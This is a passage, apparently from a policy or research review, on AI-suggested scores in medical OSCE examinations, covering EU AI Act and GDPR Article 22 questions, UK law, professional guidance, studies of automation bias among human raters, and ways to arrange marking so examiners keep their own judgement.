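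Evidence extraction is harder to classify. The Act's recital gives searching and linking as examples of preparation, which supports exempting a program that finds every mention of "cough" in a transcript. However, the draft excludes tools that label material as useful or less useful for the assessment. A program that presents a passage as proof that the candidate met an item, or reports that it found no proof, has already done part of the evaluation, so its provider would be unwise to count on an exemption.

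The case for exempting a tool that checks completed scores is stronger, but it depends on how the tool checks them. The European Commission describes software that compares an instructor's grades with that instructor's earlier ones, flags a sudden change, and leaves a human to investigate. In an OSCE, a similar program could flag an examiner whose average score fell from 15 out of 20 in the morning to 11 in the afternoon. It might well be exempt, provided that the examiner had finished marking and the reviewer looked again at the performances, not only at the flag.

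Now suppose the tool scores each recording itself and reports that the examiner gave 0 for an item where it would give 2. Although it runs after the examiner, it proposes a new assessment, which the draft does not allow under the exemption for detecting patterns. It also evaluates the candidate's performance from personal data, so it probably performs profiling and would lose every exemption. Running the tool last may well protect the examiner's independence, but does not by itself take the tool out of the high-risk class.

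A flag that turns a fail into a pass changes the candidate's legal position, so the provider could not claim instead that its system only improves a completed human activity. The draft lists flagging errors in finished work as an improvement, but it also requires that the improvement leave the legal position of the people affected unchanged.

A tool that monitors examiners may also count as profiling them. The European Commission exempts the tool that analyses instructors' grading patterns, but it treats a tool that checks recruiters' decisions as profiling when the tool evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A report that the marks at station 6 fell after lunch seems to be exempt, but a permanent "harshness score" for each examiner may not be. If the school uses that score to decide whom to employ, the separate entry in Annex III on monitoring workers' performance could also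 apply.

### Licensing bodies and the start date

A medical school's graded OSCE clearly falls under Annex III. Whether a licensing examination does is less certain, because the body that runs it may not teach anyone. In the text that Eduverse reproduces, point 3(b) also includes cases where the outcomes are used to steer people's learning "in educational and vocational training institutions at all levels".

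The words "in educational and vocational training institutions" may limit the whole entry or only the part about steering the learning process. The European Commission applies the limit to the whole entry, so a system is high-risk under point 3 only if it is intended for use within, or in the context of, such an institution. The Commission adds that these institutions may issue certificates on condition of participation. That does not describe a body that examines doctors who trained elsewhere, so a licensing body could argue that it is not covered.

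Other arguments suggest that the Act does cover licensing examinations. The phrase "evaluating learning outcomes of persons" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 56* does not mention an institution, although the full sentence concerns education and vocational training. The draft guidelines also treat systems that lead to a credential recognised by public authorities as high-risk, even when students use them voluntarily. It would be odd to cover a language certificate but not a medical licence. Where medical schools deliver the licensing examination on their own premises, its context is also hard to distinguish from education. On balance, an EU licensing body should plan as if the Act applied to it, but the guidelines were a draft for consultation in May 2026 and the question remains unsettled.

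The high-risk duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The legislators cited delayed technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* warns that older commentary giving August 2026 as the start date is now wrong.

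A system already in use before that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether a state medical school counts as a public authority depends on the country. Replacing the language model that suggests the scores might count as a significant design change, so a school should not rely on the transitional rule for software that its supplier updates every few months.

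The European Union requires institutions to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the risk class of the systems they use. For examiners, this would presumably mean some training before the examination. The earlier rule was stricter and required institutions to ensure that staff knew enough about these systems.

### When a suggestion becomes the decision

European data protection law already applies, and it may matter more in the short term. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Failing an examination required for graduation very likely has such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a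 poor basis here, because a candidate who refuses may lose the degree.

Requiring an examiner to click "accept" may not be enough to take the result outside Article 22, given the Court of Justice of the European Union's December 2023 judgment in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed the figure to banks. A bank refused an applicant a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the figure. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

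The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no protection, because the agency would claim it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score.

A supplier of OSCE software could make almost the same argument as SCHUFA, but SCHUFA was a separate company acting for its own purposes. A software supplier usually processes recordings on the school's behalf, so the school would be responsible for both the suggestion and the mark. The Court was also ruling on contracts with third parties, so applying its reasoning to examinations is an inference, though a natural one. The European Commission also expects that AI systems in education may lead to automated decisions under Article 22.

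A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the examiner drew strongly on the software's suggestions, but it does give a candidate good reason to ask whether that happened. Suppose that the software suggests 1,000 item scores and the examiner accepts 980. If only 20 suggestions were wrong and the examiner corrected all of them, the examiner clearly made the decisions. If 60 were wrong and the examiner changed 20 others at random, the acceptance rate would be the same.

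The school would have to answer by showing how the examiner worked. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, said in *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that a token human gesture is not enough to avoid Article 22. The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. The school's case would be strong if the examiner watched the station and recorded a mark before seeing the suggested score, but weak if the examiner accepted the suggestions for a whole station in bulk without opening the evidence, even if every score was correct.

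Article 22 concerns the decision that significantly affects the candidate, which is normally the examination result and not the score on a single item. If examiners accept every AI suggestion at two of 12 stations and mark the other ten themselves, it is hard to call the result solely automated. That is more open to argument for a candidate who failed only because of those two stations, and the case law doesn't settle it. If the AI suggests scores at all 12 stations and examiners approve them in bulk, the board's final signature adds little human review, because the board normally sees totals and not performances.

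### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed this part. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Secretary of State can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

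This wording suits suggested scores better than the EU's because it directly addresses the quality of human involvement, but Parliament did not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, has long advised that reviewers should weigh a recommendation, have the authority to go against it, and not just apply it routinely. That is close to the Working Party's position, so an examiner who approves a station's scores in bulk would probably not meet the standard in either the UK or the EU.

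EU law prohibits significant automated decisions, with exceptions, whereas the UK Act generally permits them, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health information. Under the UK Act, the institution must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention when they ask. A British medical school could therefore lawfully use nearly automatic scoring if it disclosed this and provided these safeguards. If it describes its examiners as the decision-makers when they are not, candidates may never learn that they have these rights. The Act covers both medical schools' OSCEs and PLAB 2, since both involve processing candidates' personal data in the UK.

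### Regulators and professional bodies

Examination rules are more explicit about AI, but few of the explicit ones cover clinical skills. Ofqual stated in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work does not comply with its rules, which call for human judgement. It is more open to AI that assists or checks human markers. Ofqual's remit includes many vocational qualifications, including some for health care workers, but not medical degrees or PLAB 2. A medical school can therefore adopt Ofqual's position as a sensible standard but is not bound by it.

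The General Medical Council sets standards for British medical schools. Its *Promoting excellence* (2015) predates these tools and has no rule on AI-suggested scores, but its requirements fit them well. Assessors must have appropriate expertise, and they are responsible for assessing the student honestly and being able to justify their decision. Citing the software's suggestion would be a weak justification. The standard makes it difficult to leave software as the only assessor at a station, though it does not specify how much an assessor may rely on help. The Council does not appear to have published a specific rule on AI marking for PLAB 2.

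In the United States, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) has published principles for the responsible use of AI in medical education. Under these principles, schools should keep human judgement central, be open about where they use AI, and monitor its effects. The principles are relevant to a school's OSCE, but they are guidance, not conditions for awarding a degree. The AAMC's separate principles on selecting students and residents do not cover clinical examinations.

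American licensing boards have concentrated on patient care. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2024) holds physicians responsible for how they use AI and expects them to be able to explain why they followed an AI recommendation. Its guidance does not govern examiners, but it would be strange to hold doctors to that standard when they treat patients and not when they decide whether a candidate may become a doctor.

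## How far human raters defer to a suggested score

Rules that rely on human oversight assume that competent examiners will usually reject a bad suggestion if they are free to. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing wrong suggestions to teachers, radiologists, pathologists and online workers and recording what they did. Every group failed to correct many of the errors. The published percentages vary widely, partly because the studies used different tasks and made different comparisons.

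### Teachers who saw a wrong score

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran the experiment closest to examination marking. In an online survey, they showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student's exercise in the teacher's own subject. The exercise had five answers and came with a list of which were correct and a score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given this score and the others that an AI system had.

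For about half of the teachers, the student had four correct answers and deserved 8, so the 5 was harsh. For the rest, the student had one correct answer and deserved 2, so the 5 was lenient. Each teacher then gave a score of their own, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's score − fair score|

A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3 in both versions, and one who added up the correct answers had a gap of 0.

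When the suggested 5 was harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points for teachers who thought the score came from a colleague and 1.58 for those who thought it came from AI. This unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. The headline result, a gap 22% larger under the AI label, comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics. The adjusted difference is 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.50. Both differences are modest on a ten-point scale, but either could cause a candidate just above the pass mark to fail.

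When the 5 was lenient, the average gap was 1.93 under the colleague's name and 1.81 under the AI label. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. An analysis that pooled both versions suggests that the AI label did more to protect harsh scores than lenient ones. Teachers still did not deal well with lenient scores, since their own scores were on average nearly two points away from the fair 2, whoever had supposedly given the 5.

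All the teachers saw a suggested score of 5, so the experiment compares two labels on the same suggestion and cannot show how they would have scored without one. Some might still have given a 3 or 4 to a student with one correct answer, because they dislike giving a 2. Goulas and colleagues may well be right that the teachers anchored strongly on the recommended score, but only a comparison with a group that saw no score could establish this.

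Goulas and Megalokonomou have since planned a trial with such a group. In *Teacher Biases and AI* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), 3,000 teachers were to mark handwritten student work: 1,000 without AI, 1,000 with an ordinary chatbot, and 1,000 with an assistant built to give either fair or harsh guidance. The registration contains no results because it dates from January 2026 and the trial was due to end that July. Even this design differs from a prescored examination form, because a teacher with a chatbot can choose not to ask it for a score.

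### Why the AI label made a difference

After grading, the teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility, from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect worked through each perception. For harsh scores, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares total more than 100% because the ratings overlap, so they can't be separate causes. For lenient scores, all five perceptions worked in the opposite direction. Teachers rated the AI lower than the colleague, and this went with stricter correction.

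The paper says that teachers let the harsh score stand because the AI label made the grader seem more competent. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, although the gap was smaller for harsh scores, perhaps because strictness looks like competence. The teachers also gave these ratings after they had graded, so some teachers may have been justifying what they had just done.

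The finding that teachers distrusted AI and still deferred to it is easier to accept. On average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade and had ethical doubts about it. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says this contradiction was the most surprising result. An examination team therefore can't assume that examiners who say they are sceptical of the software will correct it.

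The label's effect was largest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities, and those who felt confident with technology, at 0.44 to 0.53 points in each group. It was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those in science and mathematics, and those less confident with technology. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* emphasises these differences. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. The figures measure how much more a group deferred to AI than to a colleague, so a group with a figure near zero may have corrected both sources' scores well or both badly. Choosing examiners by age or qualifications on this evidence would be a mistake.

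### Radiologists who saw a wrong category

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known clinical result. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

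*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, breaks the results down by experience. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was right to 45.5% when it was wrong.

The difference of up to 60 percentage points includes a gain from good suggestions as well as a loss from bad ones. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings made without AI. To illustrate with an invented figure, if an inexperienced reader working alone would have been right 60% of the time, a correct suggestion added 20 percentage points and a wrong one took away 40.

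A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, adds the missing comparison between reading with and without AI. Nine readers assessed 20 cases both ways. In some cases, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. The table shows how often readers rated these cases "unremarkable", the lowest rating, next to the mammography results.

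| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | False-alarm scans rated unremarkable, no AI | False-alarm scans rated unremarkable, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each aneurysm figure is based on only 30 readings, so the flat result for very experienced readers could partly be chance. But the comparison with unaided reading makes it much clearer that the AI's false alarms changed the inexperienced readers' minds.

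Software can also mislead people by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. When the AI misses a cancer, the reader has no suggestion to disagree with, and an examiner faces the same problem when the software highlights no evidence for a checklist item.

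In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Together with the Greek results, this suggests that the main danger is seeing someone else's answer, and that the AI label adds little to it. An examination team would therefore not solve the problem by hiding that a suggested score came from software.

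Training may not stop people from deferring to AI suggestions. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. Half of the physicians received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it. A short warning on a login page seems unlikely to do more than the course did.

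### Reversals and partial shifts

An examiner can adopt a wrong suggestion completely, changing "done" to "not done", or move only partway towards it, giving 7 to a performance that seemed worth an 8 because the screen showed a 6. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both effects by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

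The researchers measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the level a laboratory needs for a certain genetic test. They counted a case whenever an expert's estimate without AI was on the correct side of the threshold, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and the expert's second estimate was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%.

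The 7% figure may overstate the experts' resistance, because the 560 estimates include all those where the AI was right and could not have led them into error. If the AI had been on the wrong side for five of the 20 images, the 28 experts would have had at most 140 chances to follow it into error, and 38 would be at least 27% of them. Because the 7% is not the share of wrong suggestions that experts accepted, it is not directly comparable with the mammography figures. It also includes some changes unrelated to the AI, since an expert who estimates 24% one week may well estimate 27% two weeks later.

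The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, although the second look at the images may also have helped. But when experts moved their estimates across the 25% line to agree with the AI, they were wrong 38 times and right 29 times. Suggested scores in an exam with a pass mark could likewise bring most marks closer to the truth but put some candidates on the wrong side of the pass mark.

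For anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the final estimate from the expert's own first estimate and the AI's prediction:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

The experts gave the AI's prediction almost as much weight as their own judgment. This can be reasonable, because the average of two estimates is better than either one if the judges are equally good and make unrelated errors. But the experts also moved towards the AI's prediction when it was poor, though by less.

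Some of the 0.44 probably reflects experts correcting their own errors rather than anchoring. An expert who misjudged an image at first and looked more carefully the second time would get closer to the truth, and so closer to any roughly correct AI prediction, even if they ignored it. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how large this effect was.

Under the countdown, experts gave more weight to the AI's prediction (0.48, up from 0.41) and less to their own estimate (0.50, down from 0.57). There were 19 reversals in each condition, but the final estimates in those cases were further from the truth under the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. This difference in error is tentative because there were so few cases. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working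 alone. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an examiner's confidence in a final score may partly reflect the suggestion.

### When a correction takes more work

In the radiology and pathology studies, disagreeing with the AI took no more effort than agreeing. Examination software often makes disagreeing harder, because an examiner can accept a score with one click but has to enter a new score, and sometimes a reason, to change it.

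In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "the 2020 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to decide whether the statement was correct. The researchers had written all the statements. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to find and type the right one. The results came from the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

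Workers who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics. The extra work made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the objection was justified, although the paper's abstract stresses the lost corrections.

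If the software is right 95% of the time, discouraging examiners from changing its suggested scores will probably improve overall agreement, because far more of the suggestions are right than wrong. But candidates who received a wrong score would be less likely to have it corrected, and they are the ones who need a human decision.

The kind of error affected how often workers caught it more than the amount of work did. Workers caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to apply a rule from the instructions to spot the error. A clinical examiner would similarly find it easy to notice that the software had quoted a sentence about alcohol as evidence for a question about smoking. It is harder to notice that the software had given full credit where the scoring form allows only partial credit, because the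 quotation is accurate and the examiner has to remember the rule.

Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, but this made no meaningful difference to how workers treated the rest. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference either, though such a small and unlikely reward is weak evidence of how people with more at stake would behave. Workers who had expressed negative attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate and caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the workers had answered the survey. This result is compatible with the Greek one, since a sceptical rater can be more careful than an enthusiastic one and still miss many errors.

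### Overriding suggestions that were right

Raters also reject good suggestions. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, one correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. The pathologists seemed reluctant to accept any prediction, right or wrong, that moved their estimate across the 25% line, and they did so in only 67 of 560 estimates.

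In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports a median score of 76% with access and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians could have gained far more from it than they did. The trial did not measure why. They may have dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, or asked poor questions and never seen those answers.

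In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues (2026) trained a version of ChatGPT-4 to classify examination questions by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of cognitive demand that runs from remembering a fact to evaluating and creating. The model agreed with expert classifications on 95 of 100 questions. Four experienced professors then classified questions themselves and saw the model's answers. They ended up agreeing with the model 75.2% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right only 29.4% of the time, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

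That percentage is weak evidence. It matches five correct decisions out of 17 by a single professor, and the paper's detailed table covers only two of the four professors. With 17 cases, the true rate could be from about 10% to 56%. The 17 cases also came from questions on which the professor had initially disagreed with the expert standard, so the selection favoured the model. The paper does not explain how the professor could keep an answer that contradicted the standard and still be correct in five cases.

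The choice of questions may also have favoured the model. The paper describes the professors' questions in one place as a different set and in another as coming from the 200 used in the first phase, when the researchers were developing the model. If the second description is right, the researchers had already given the model expert answers to these questions, and the same expert set the standard in both phases.

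The model also misclassified all four test questions that required analysis as questions of understanding, a consistent error that an average would not show. A professor who changed "understand" to "analyse" therefore had a good chance of being right, whereas one who changed "remember" probably did not. Examiners would benefit from knowing which items their software usually gets wrong, since a general warning that AI makes mistakes encourages them to doubt good and bad suggestions alike.

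Even so, overrides can do harm. On a yes/no item, each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error, so examiners improve on the software only if more than half of their overrides are right. Suppose the software makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 are wrong. An examiner corrects 40 of these but also changes 60 that were right. The examiner has caught 80% of the software's errors, yet the final scores contain 70 errors, 20 more than if the examiner had accepted every suggestion. But some errors matter more than others. If the 40 corrected errors all affected a few candidates with the same accent, and the 60 new ones were scattered over the whole group, the examiner may still have prevented more wrong results than they caused.

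Lopes and colleagues recommend that professors document their reasons whenever they override the AI, because they believe this would disrupt automation bias. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests the opposite. If raters must give a written reason only when they disagree, they will probably disagree less often, including when they are right.

### What should carry over to clinical examiners

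None of the raters in these experiments was scoring a clinical examination. The Brazilian professors came closest by profession, but they were classifying questions rather than judging candidates. Evaluators at UT Southwestern do accept or override suggested OSCE scores, but the published figures come from routine use, not a controlled comparison. Any claim about how often clinical examiners would miss a wrong suggestion is therefore inferred from studies of different people and tasks.

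Clinical examiners probably also move towards a suggested score, and there is no obvious reason why they would be an exception. The tendency appeared with images and numbers, among specialists and online workers, and with advice attributed to people and to machines. Its strength will probably depend on whether examiners form their own view before seeing the suggestion, and on how easily they can check the evidence.

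Examiners at a live station are likely to defer most on the items they observed least well. An examiner who clearly remembers the candidate asking about a night-time cough has a good reason to reject "not done". The pathologists had formed their own view two weeks earlier and may have remembered little of it, so their results probably overstate how far examiners would move from a fresh and definite judgement. But an examiner who missed an item while watching the candidate's hands has no memory to check the suggestion against, and usually no time to replay the recording. The countdown results are relevant here, because an examiner with 20 items to confirm in two minutes has less time for each than the pathologists had for an image.

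The timing of the suggestions matters greatly. If they appear while the candidate is still talking, the examiner never forms a complete view independently and loses most of the advantage of having been in the room.

Scoring a recorded station is more like reading a mammogram. The evidence stays available, but checking it takes effort, and the examiner may see the suggestion before watching anything. The fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39% is the most worrying result for this format. The breast-screening readers had the entire image in front of them, whereas an examiner who watches only the three highlighted minutes of a ten-minute recording has not seen the rest, so omissions could well be a bigger problem in examinations than in radiology.

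A written note is the easiest to check, because the examiner can read all of it in a minute or two. The Greek teachers and the online workers had similar material, with the evidence and the suggestion side by side. Examiners should be good at catching a suggestion that contradicts the plain words of the note, but they will probably be much worse at catching one that misapplies the scoring rule, for instance by crediting a vague test in a treatment plan. The Greek result for harsh scores applies most directly here. GPT-4 was harsh on the clinical reports in Madrid, and if examiners behave like those teachers, they will correct less of that harshness than they would if a colleague had marked the reports.

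Examiners can more easily shift partway towards a suggested total or broad domain score than towards a suggested mark on a checklist item. An examiner who would have given 8 out of 12 and sees a suggested 6 might settle on 7 without feeling that they had deferred. A yes/no item has no halfway score, so any deference reverses the examiner's mark.

The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. The mammography study had wrong suggestions in 12 of its last 40 cases, and the emissions study in four of its last seven. Software that an examination team had tested properly would be wrong far less often. Rarer errors mean less total harm, but examiners may become less alert after 50 suggestions with nothing to correct. The experiments were also short. The Greek survey typically took seven minutes, and none of the others involved more than about 60 judgements in a round. An examiner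 who sees 32 candidates and confirms 20 items for each makes 640 decisions, and these experiments don't show how carefully they would make the last hundred.

Higher stakes could have the opposite effect. The participants' wrong answers had no consequences for a student or a patient, whereas a clinical examiner may have to justify a fail on appeal. This might make examiners more careful, but it might also make them more inclined to accept the suggestion, if they expect more questions for overruling the software than for following it.

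It is also uncertain whether experience protects raters. It did so in all three studies that compared readers of medical images by experience, but the label's effect on the Greek teachers did not vary with their years of teaching. Clinical examiners need experience in both medicine and examining. A consultant with 20 years of practice may be using a station's scoring form for the first time. That consultant will recognise a bad diagnosis at once but know no better than a novice what earns partial credit for explaining it.

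Examiners who use suggested scores for a long time may become worse at scoring without them, which a single session would not reveal. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began to use AI that detects adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. When they performed colonoscopies without AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. If examiners declined in the same way, a school that switched off its suggestions after a fault would be relying on people who scored less well unaided than they once had.

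An examination team could measure most of this directly with recordings from a mock OSCE. It would need at least three groups of examiners scoring the same performances: one without suggestions, one with the software's real suggestions, and one with some of those suggestions deliberately made too harsh and some too lenient. The studies of Greek teachers and mammograms lacked the first group. Without it, the team could not tell whether an examiner had followed a wrong suggestion or would have made the same mistake alone.

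## Arranging the marking so that the examiner still judges

How far an examiner defers to the software probably depends on what the screen shows and when, both of which the examination team controls. The team can show the suggested score before the examiner judges, show only the extracted evidence, withhold the suggestion until the examiner has entered a score, or use the software only to check finished scores. No published study seems to compare all four with clinical examiners, so the choice has to rest on studies of other raters, one study of examiners in virtual reality, and some calculations about time.

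Take a ten-minute station with 20 checklist items. Suppose an examiner can fill in the form while watching, needs ten seconds to read a highlighted passage and decide on an item, and needs 40 seconds to replay part of the recording and settle a disagreement. Suppose also that the examiner and the software disagree on three items, and that software which only checks afterwards raises one flag. With these invented figures, the examiner time per candidate would be:

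| Arrangement | Live station, after the candidate leaves | Recorded station, watched in full | Recorded station, highlights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested score first | 3 min 20 s | 13 min 20 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Evidence without a score | 3 min 20 s | 13 min 20 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Examiner first, then the disagreements | 2 min | 12 min | – |
| Software checks afterwards | 40 s, which can wait | 10 min 40 s | – |

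Only the arrangement in the last column saves time, because the examiner has not watched the performance. An institution that buys the software to save examiner time may therefore save it only by leaving recordings that nobody has watched in full. At a live station, an examiner with no form to fill in might watch the candidate more closely, which would be a gain, but nobody appears to have measured this.

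### Showing the suggested score first

Here the software fills in the whole form. The examiner reads each suggested score and its passage, then accepts, modifies or rejects the score. This gives the weakest protection against deference, because the examiner never records what they would have decided alone. If the final score matches the suggestion, nobody can tell afterwards whether the examiner agreed with it or just left it there.

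Showing examiners the AI's suggestion before they judge may not lower average accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI served as a first or a second opinion. But averages hide the few candidates whose suggested scores were wrong, so they can't show on their own that the order doesn't matter.

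This arrangement best suits written notes in a practice OSCE, where the evidence is quick to check and the stakes are low.

### Showing the evidence without a score

The software can instead link passages to each item and leave the score blank. The examiner reads the passage, decides whether it meets the criterion and enters the score. The examiner has no suggested score to anchor on and has to apply the scoring rule, the step where the online workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues missed most errors.

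The weakness is that the selection of evidence hints at the answer. A highlighted sentence suggests that a step was done, and an empty space suggests that it wasn't. Evidence can also persuade people of the wrong thing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a language model. When the model's answer came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. That drop is too large to ignore, though some of the difference may come from people whom the answer had already convinced, because the physicians themselves rated whether the citations supported it.

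A team can reduce the problem by showing more of the source. For each highlighted passage, the screen should include the surrounding exchange, so the examiner can see, for example, that the candidate asked about the cough at night and then talked over the answer. For an item without a passage, it should show the closest matches and a search box for the transcript. Checking this material takes longer than the ten seconds in the table, and under pressure many examiners would probably skip it. Evidence without a score therefore suits written notes much better than long recordings.

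### Scoring first and then seeing the suggestion

In this arrangement, the examiner enters a score for every item and the program locks it. The AI's suggestion then appears, and the examiner keeps or changes the score. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they force people to think before accepting an answer.

In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) tested this order in the real selection process of a non-profit in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in deprived rural schools. Applicants write six essays, which trained evaluators grade from 1 to 5 against written criteria, and a total of 18 or more earns an interview. The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three routes. Evaluators alone decided who advanced on one route, and GPT-4 alone on another. On the third, assisted route, the evaluator graded each essay,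 then saw GPT-4's grade beside the essay and the criteria, and had to enter a grade again. For half of the assisted applications, the screen also showed GPT-4's reasons.

The evaluators' first grades matched GPT-4's only 36% of the time, and GPT-4 was usually more generous. When the two differed, evaluators revised their grade in 28.5% of cases, often by a single point, but 80.6% of their final grades in these cases still differed from GPT-4's. Evaluators therefore overrode about 52% of all GPT-4's suggestions. They deferred to the AI much less than the radiologists in the mammography study did.

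The assisted route did not clearly improve the selection, however. When evaluators worked alone, 20.6% of applicants eventually received an offer. That share was about 5 percentage points higher with the assisted route, a difference that could easily be chance, and about 17 points higher with GPT-4 alone. The share hired was 14.9% when evaluators worked alone, about 2 points higher with the assisted route, and about 11 points higher with GPT-4 alone.

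The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because its generous grades sent far more applicants to interview, where anyone who averaged at least 50 out of 100 received an offer. When Awuah and colleagues compared only the top 50 applicants on each route (more with ties), GPT-4 alone still beat the evaluators alone by 17 points, but its lead of about 9 points over the assisted route was no longer statistically significant. But GPT-4's grades predicted interview results better than the evaluators' first grades did, so the evaluators probably rejected a good deal of useful advice.

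Scoring first can therefore make people stubborn, as examiners can anchor on their own first score. The physicians in *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, also committed to an assessment before seeing the AI's output. They improved with its help but did not perform as well as the model alone, and the paper suggests anchoring on the first hypothesis as one possible reason.

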